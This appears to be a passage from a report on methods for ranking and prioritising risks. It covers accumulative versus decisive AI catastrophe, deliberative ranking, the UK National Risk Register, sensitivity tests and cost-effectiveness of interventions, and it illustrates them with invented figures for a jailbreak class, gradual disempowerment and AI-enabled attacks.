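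### Slow build-up and sudden collapse

Some broad risks need a narrow event to set them off. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

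Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A more resilient society might have recovered from the same attack. Gradual disempowerment differs because it can become permanent without any trigger or collapse.

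Critics could object that past societies recovered from collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. Another objection is that accumulating risks are too complex to track. She agrees that they are complex and argues that this calls for monitoring and system-dynamics simulations, though the paper doesn't run any.

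An ordinary success with the jailbreak causes a loss of $500 million, and an accumulative catastrophe adds a small chance of a much larger loss. Closing the class prevents 0.12 successful attacks a year (20 attempts times the gain of 0.6 percentage points). If one success in 100,000 triggered a collapse worth $100 trillion, the marginal contribution would rise from $60 million to $180 million a year. Nobody can measure a chance that small, yet the collapse would account for two-thirds of the total, and its chance would grow as society became more fragile.

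When a harm requires several causes together, their marginal contributions add up to more than the total risk. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that society becomes fragile and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that something triggers a collapse. The total risk is 10 per cent. Preventing the fragility would remove all of it, and so would preventing every trigger, so the two marginal contributions add up to 20 percentage points. For causes that can replace one another, such as the ten jailbreak classes, the contributions add up to less than the total.

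In practice, the triggers can also replace one another. A war, a financial crash or an attack using a different jailbreak could each set off the collapse, so closing one class of jailbreak would hardly change the chance of collapse. Making society less fragile protects against all of these triggers. If the accumulative account is right, this favors resilience over individual repairs, and the $100 trillion should count in only one record, either the jailbreak's or the collapse's.

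## Testing a ranking and turning it into priorities

A ranking of several risks on one scale might change if different people judged the risks or if the risks were divided differently. Researchers and governments have ranked hazards as different as earthquakes and anthrax attacks for decades. Some have measured how much people agree, while others have concluded that nobody should put such hazards on one scale.

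### Ranking by deliberation

In 2001, Florig, Morgan and colleagues published the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks, which combines written evidence with group discussion. It has five steps:

1. The organisers define the risks.
2. They choose attributes to describe every risk, such as average deaths per year and how well scientists understand it.
3. They write a summary sheet for each risk, all in the same format.
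4. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks, individually and in groups.
5. The organisers analyse the rankings and the sources of disagreement.

Participants rank the risks in two ways. In the holistic ranking, they order the risks by overall concern. In the multiattribute ranking, they state how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers calculate an order from these weights. A large difference between the two rankings suggests that a participant overlooked something in the sheets or cares about something the attributes leave out.

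Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested both procedures with 218 risk managers, who ranked the health and safety risks to students at a fictitious middle school. The two procedures produced reasonably consistent rankings for individuals and for groups. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about the importance of particular attributes. Both kinds of agreement were lower for a set of risks the researchers called high-variance.

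Lundberg and Willis prepared summary sheets for their ten homeland security hazards, and ordinary Americans used them to rank the hazards in workshops. They were most concerned about pandemic influenza, followed by hurricanes and earthquakes. They agreed more as the workshops went on, and their own rankings moved closer to those calculated from the attributes. They agreed least about terrorist nuclear detonations and toxic chemical accidents, which could do great damage but have very uncertain probabilities. Gradual disempowerment has both features, so a panel would probably disagree about it too.

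Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure came last, which shows how quickly a ranking can go out of date. Lundberg and Willis did the underlying research in 2010 and early 2011. Such attacks were so rare then that the two researchers used computer failures in public transport and a 2003 blackout as substitutes.

Agreement between participants also doesn't show that they are right, because they all read the same sheets. Participants in the homeland security workshops reported relying more on what they learned there than on what they already knew. This gives the people who write the sheets great influence. If one sheet described the worst case of a risk and another described a typical case, the discussion might not correct the mismatch.

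The method doesn't solve the problem of granularity either. A committee of the US National Research Council (2009) proposed a similar method for ranking the products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates. The agency's draft list of 28 categories put "vaccines" and "processed food" beside "patient cables and lead wires". The committee warned that such different levels of specificity could obscure the value of the ranking. Listing a jailbreak class beside gradual disempowerment would cause the same problem, and the organisers would have to fix it in the first step.

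### How a national register compares unlike risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), it contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. To make the risks comparable, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Earlier government guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that this prevents officials from comparing one risk's best case with another's worst case.

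Officials then score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, using seven dimensions that range from human welfare to international order. They also put its likelihood in one of five bands:

| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The likelihood score is based on the chance over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for attacks, because malicious threats change more quickly. The shorter period is reasonable, but it makes attacks look less likely than accidents or natural hazards with the same yearly chance on the same chart. For example, if a cyberattack and a flood both have a constant yearly chance of about 2 per cent, the cyberattack has a 4 per cent chance over two years and scores 3, while the flood has a 9.6 per cent chance over five years and scores 4.

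The earlier guidance also had rules about the level of detail. Officials could leave out a risk if a more likely risk had a similar impact, or if its description was too specific for them to assess. They would probably have excluded the jailbreak class and treated it as part of a cyberattack scenario.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the 2019 assessment, found that using a single scenario for each risk could mask the cumulative risk from that scenario's many variants, and that some scenarios were more specific than others. The most serious example is the pandemic scenario, which officials had based on influenza before COVID-19 arrived, as *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) acknowledges. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended replacing single scenarios with a wider range for each kind of risk. The government has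 since broadened its approach to pandemics to cover all five routes of transmission, but the register still uses one reasonable worst-case scenario per risk.

A cyberattack's impact rating can depend on which entries a register contains. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an earlier register rated the impact of cyberattacks on infrastructure as a group "moderate", but rated a separate scenario, in which the national electricity network fails, "catastrophic". A cyberattack that brought down the network could belong under either. The 2026 edition divides cyberattacks further, with new scenarios for attacks on digital infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

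### Chronic risks and the place of AI

Slow harms fit badly into a register of emergencies because they have no single event to score. Under the earlier guidance, officials were to describe a "chronic" risk as an increase or decrease over a stated period. An invented example for gradual disempowerment is "the share of government decisions that officials can still reverse falls from 95 to 60 per cent within ten years". A statement this specific gives every assessor the same thing to estimate.

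The Royal Academy of Engineering found that comparing chronic risks with sudden ones remained difficult, and recommended a "separate but linked process" for chronic risks. The UK government now has such a process, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks under seven themes. Resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs appeared on the register's main chart in 2020, but the government now counts it as chronic. The two processes are linked because officials responsible for sudden risks must show how chronic risks could cause or worsen the sudden ones.

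The 2026 guide classifies the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk and says that the government monitors how AI affects the register's other risks, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that a separate AI risk register in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes such scenarios.

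The jailbreak class would therefore contribute to a sudden risk, and gradual disempowerment would be a chronic one. Loss of control is harder to place. A sudden loss of control would meet the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that needs an emergency response. Treating AI as a single chronic risk could hide the difference between acute and chronic AI risks, although the department's separate register may address this.

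### The case against a single scale

The US Department of Homeland Security once hoped to compare risks ranging from hurricanes to terrorism in one analysis. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) advised against a fully integrated analysis, which it considered impractical and likely to be inaccurate or misleading. Integrated analysis combines all risks using a common metric, while comparative analysis examines each risk and compares them without one.

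Its main reason was that analyses of different risks produce different kinds of results, with very different amounts of uncertainty, and no established method could reduce them to one meaningful number. The department's models for natural hazards had a solid record of data and testing, but its terrorism models did not. Terrorists also respond to defences. The National Research Council committee explained that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is inadequate for terrorism because a change in one factor can change the others. For example, protecting a city's airport may make its railway station a more attractive target.

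Lundberg and Willis's later work supports the committee. For some hazards, their low and high estimates of the same kind of harm differed by a factor of 100 or even 1,000. They concluded that the estimates were too imprecise to separate the hazards by numbers alone.

The objection applies strongly to AI. Attackers can switch to another jailbreak when a developer closes one, and nobody has a tested model of gradual disempowerment. But people who refuse to use a common scale still end up comparing the risks. A foundation that gives $10 million to each of two causes has judged how much each deserves, even if it never wrote down a figure. An explicit estimate lets other people see and criticise that judgement. It should keep a wide range and state the moral assumptions separately, so that a precise-looking total doesn't hide them.

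The committee recommended qualitative comparisons, with structured expert judgement where useful, and better documentation and outside expert review. It was more optimistic about putting different ways of managing risk into one quantitative model, because a single investment might reduce losses from both natural hazards and terrorism. Comparing options can also be easier because some errors cancel out. If an assessor estimates the cost of a blackout at twice its true value, every measure that prevents blackouts looks twice as valuable, but the ranking of those measures stays the same.

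### Testing the finished ranking

An assessor can find out how much a ranking depends on its assumptions by changing them and ranking the risks again. Four changes cover most of the problems of granularity:

- Divide the risks in two or three other ways, such as by victim instead of by technology.
- Lengthen or shorten the horizon.
- Change the severity scale, including the value of harms that have no market price.
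- Merge nested risks.

The assessor should choose the alternative sets of categories before seeing their results, because someone who tries enough sets can usually find one that favours a preferred risk.

The table applies these tests to five entries. All the figures are invented and show expected losses in billions of dollars, with ranks in brackets. The baseline covers five years and values the permanent loss of human influence at $20 trillion. The probability of that loss follows the rising path from the earlier example, 0.5 per cent over five years and 10 per cent over 25. The jailbreak class causes losses of $100 million a year, as before, until the developer closes it after five years. The cyberattack entry also includes those losses.

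| Entry | Baseline | Cyberattacks split in two | 25-year horizon | Lost influence valued at $100 trillion | Jailbreak merged into cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks with AI help | 600 (1) | 600 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 600 (1) | 600 (1) |
| Cyberattacks that use AI | 300 (2) | 160 (3) and 140 (4) | 1,500 (3) | 300 (3) | 300 (2) |
| Scams that use AI | 200 (3) | 200 (2) | 1,000 (4) | 200 (4) | 200 (3) |
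| Gradual disempowerment | 100 (4) | 100 (5) | 2,000 (2) | 500 (2) | 100 (4) |
| Jailbreak class | 0.5 (5) | 0.5 (6) | 0.5 (5) | 0.5 (5) | No separate entry |

Biological attacks rank first in every column. Gradual disempowerment moves from fourth to second when the assessor extends the horizon or places a higher value on human influence. A funder awarding one grant for each of the top two risks would always support work on biological attacks, but the second grant could go to cyberattacks, scams or gradual disempowerment. The funder should therefore settle the disputed assumptions before awarding the second grant.

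Rank stability can also be a number:

rank stability = pairs of entries that keep their order / all pairs

Five entries form ten pairs. With the longer horizon, gradual disempowerment overtakes both cyberattacks and scams, which reverses two pairs. The other eight keep their order, so stability is 80 per cent. This figure is useful for comparing whole lists, but a swap at the top affects it no more than a swap at the bottom. A funder with money for two grants learns more from the range of ranks that each risk received.

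Changing one assumption at a time can miss important reversals in the ranking. If the horizon is 25 years and the value is $100 trillion, the expected loss from gradual disempowerment is $10 trillion, which puts it ahead of biological attacks. An assessor who considers both assumptions reasonable has to report that first place is also uncertain.

A rank that stays stable in these tests doesn't depend much on how the assessor drew up the list, but the estimates behind it could still be wrong. The National Research Council's 2010 review notes that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten, or more, is common in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards. In the baseline, biological attacks lead cyberattacks by only a factor of two, so an error of that size could reverse their order.

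A ranking should therefore come with an explanation. *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck, 2000) argues that decision makers need a "thick description" of where people agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause problems. For the example above, it might read: "Biological attacks came first in all five versions. Gradual disempowerment ranked between second and fifth, depending mainly on the time horizon and the value placed on human influence. It came first when the horizon was long and the value was high."

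### One list or several linked lists

A single list works best when all its entries are at the same level of detail and one group of people can act on them. An AI lab with twenty jailbreaks to fix this week needs a single list of weaknesses. A regulator planning for emergencies can rank sudden events by the harm they could do. Neither list should include gradual disempowerment, but someone in each organisation should record where it does appear.

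Separate lists suit a regulator with wider responsibilities. For AI, one list could cover slow processes, another events such as cyberattacks, and a third weaknesses. The parent, child and causal-link fields of the common record would connect the lists. The entry for the jailbreak class would link to the entry for cyberattacks that use AI, so officials could see that the weakness makes those attacks more likely without ranking the two against each other. If several events were linked to the same weakness, fixing it would become more urgent.

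The earlier UK guidance distinguishes linked risks from compound risks. Linked risks share a cause, or one causes the other, as when a storm causes a flood. Compound risks have separate causes, but one makes the other much more harmful, as when a cold spell coincides with a fuel shortage. Gradual disempowerment and a cyberattack could be compound risks. If officials no longer knew how to run essential services without AI, an attack that disabled the AI systems would do more damage, even if dependence on AI played no part in causing the attack. The UK assessment did not score such combinations, so the regulator would need to examine the worst ones separately.

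Linked lists don't settle how much to spend on each list. A lab or regulator may not need to decide this if different teams already have their own budgets and duties, but a funder who can support any of this work needs to decide how to divide the money.

### Ranking interventions instead of risks

Funders usually get more help from a ranking of interventions by the harm they avert per unit of cost:

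priority = expected harm averted / cost

The National Research Council's 2009 report describes how a group of scientists and managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems in 1987. The agency's science advisers later pointed out that ranking the actions that could reduce risks would probably give a different order, because some large risks are very expensive to reduce, while some small ones offer cheap and reliable "bargains". The UK government similarly explains in *Factsheet 2 National Security Risk Assessment* that a higher priority does not automatically mean more money, because some capabilities cost more than others and some already have enough.

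This table gives one possible intervention for each of the five risks. The costs and effects are again invented, and cover five years:

| Intervention | Rank of the risk in the baseline | Cost | Harm averted | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders | 1 | $2 billion | $30 billion | $15 |
| Offline backups for hospitals | 2 | $1 billion | $20 billion | $20 |
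| Delays on suspicious bank transfers | 3 | $500 million | $15 billion | $30 |
| Training officials to work without AI | 4 | $50 million | $100 million to $1 billion | $2 to $20 |
| Closing the jailbreak class | 5 | $3 million | $300 million | $100 |

The smallest risk now has the intervention with the highest return. A funder who closed the jailbreak class and paid for the bank delays would spend $503 million and avert $15.3 billion of harm. Spending the same amount on DNA screening would avert only about $7.5 billion, even though biological attacks are the largest risk. But closing the jailbreak class can't use more than $3 million, so its high return doesn't help much in deciding where to spend a billion.

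The $300 million for the jailbreak class is its marginal contribution over five years. If the developer would have closed the class after six weeks anyway, the return would fall to a little over $2 per dollar. If the training programme's effect lasted 25 years, its return would rise to $40 to $400 averted per dollar, while the ratios for interventions that need new funding every five years would stay the same. A ranking of interventions therefore needs the same tests as a ranking of risks.

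Some interventions also reduce several risks. The UK government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services. Offline backups would help a hospital after a cyberattack, a flood or a software fault. A government should count all of these benefits, so an AI safety funder who counted only the AI-related benefit would undervalue the backups.

The strongest argument against relying entirely on this method is that it can rank only interventions already proposed. Narrow weaknesses usually have an obvious fix, but broad risks may need years of research before anyone can propose one. The committee advising the Food and Drug Administration observed that interventions tend to concern individual products, not whole categories. A funder who always chose the intervention with the highest measured return could therefore keep fixing jailbreaks and never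 learn how to prevent gradual disempowerment. One remedy is to include research as an intervention and estimate the value of its possible findings, although that estimate will be very uncertain.

### When the number of categories decides the budget

Funders sometimes avoid these estimates by giving each category the same amount. If a funder divided $100 million equally among the five baseline entries, each would receive $20 million. The jailbreak class would get as much as biological attacks, although its expected loss is 1,200 times smaller. Cyberattacks and the jailbreak class that contributes to them would together receive $40 million.

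If someone replaces the cyberattack entry with six entries, one for each kind of target, the list has ten entries and each receives $10 million. Cyberattacks and the jailbreak class together now get $70 million, while biological attacks and gradual disempowerment each lose half their funding, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risks. People who want more money for their field would have a reason to ask for more categories, although splitting a risk would push its parts down a ranked list.

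Giving each linked list an equal share of the budget has the same fault at the level of lists. If there were three lists and gradual disempowerment were the only entry among the slow processes, it would get a third of the budget, whatever the size of the risk.

A funder can check for this error by splitting one entry in two on paper while keeping the interventions and evidence the same. The two parts together should receive as much funding as the original entry. If they receive more, the number of categories is influencing the budget, and the funder should set a total for the parent entry before dividing it among the parts.
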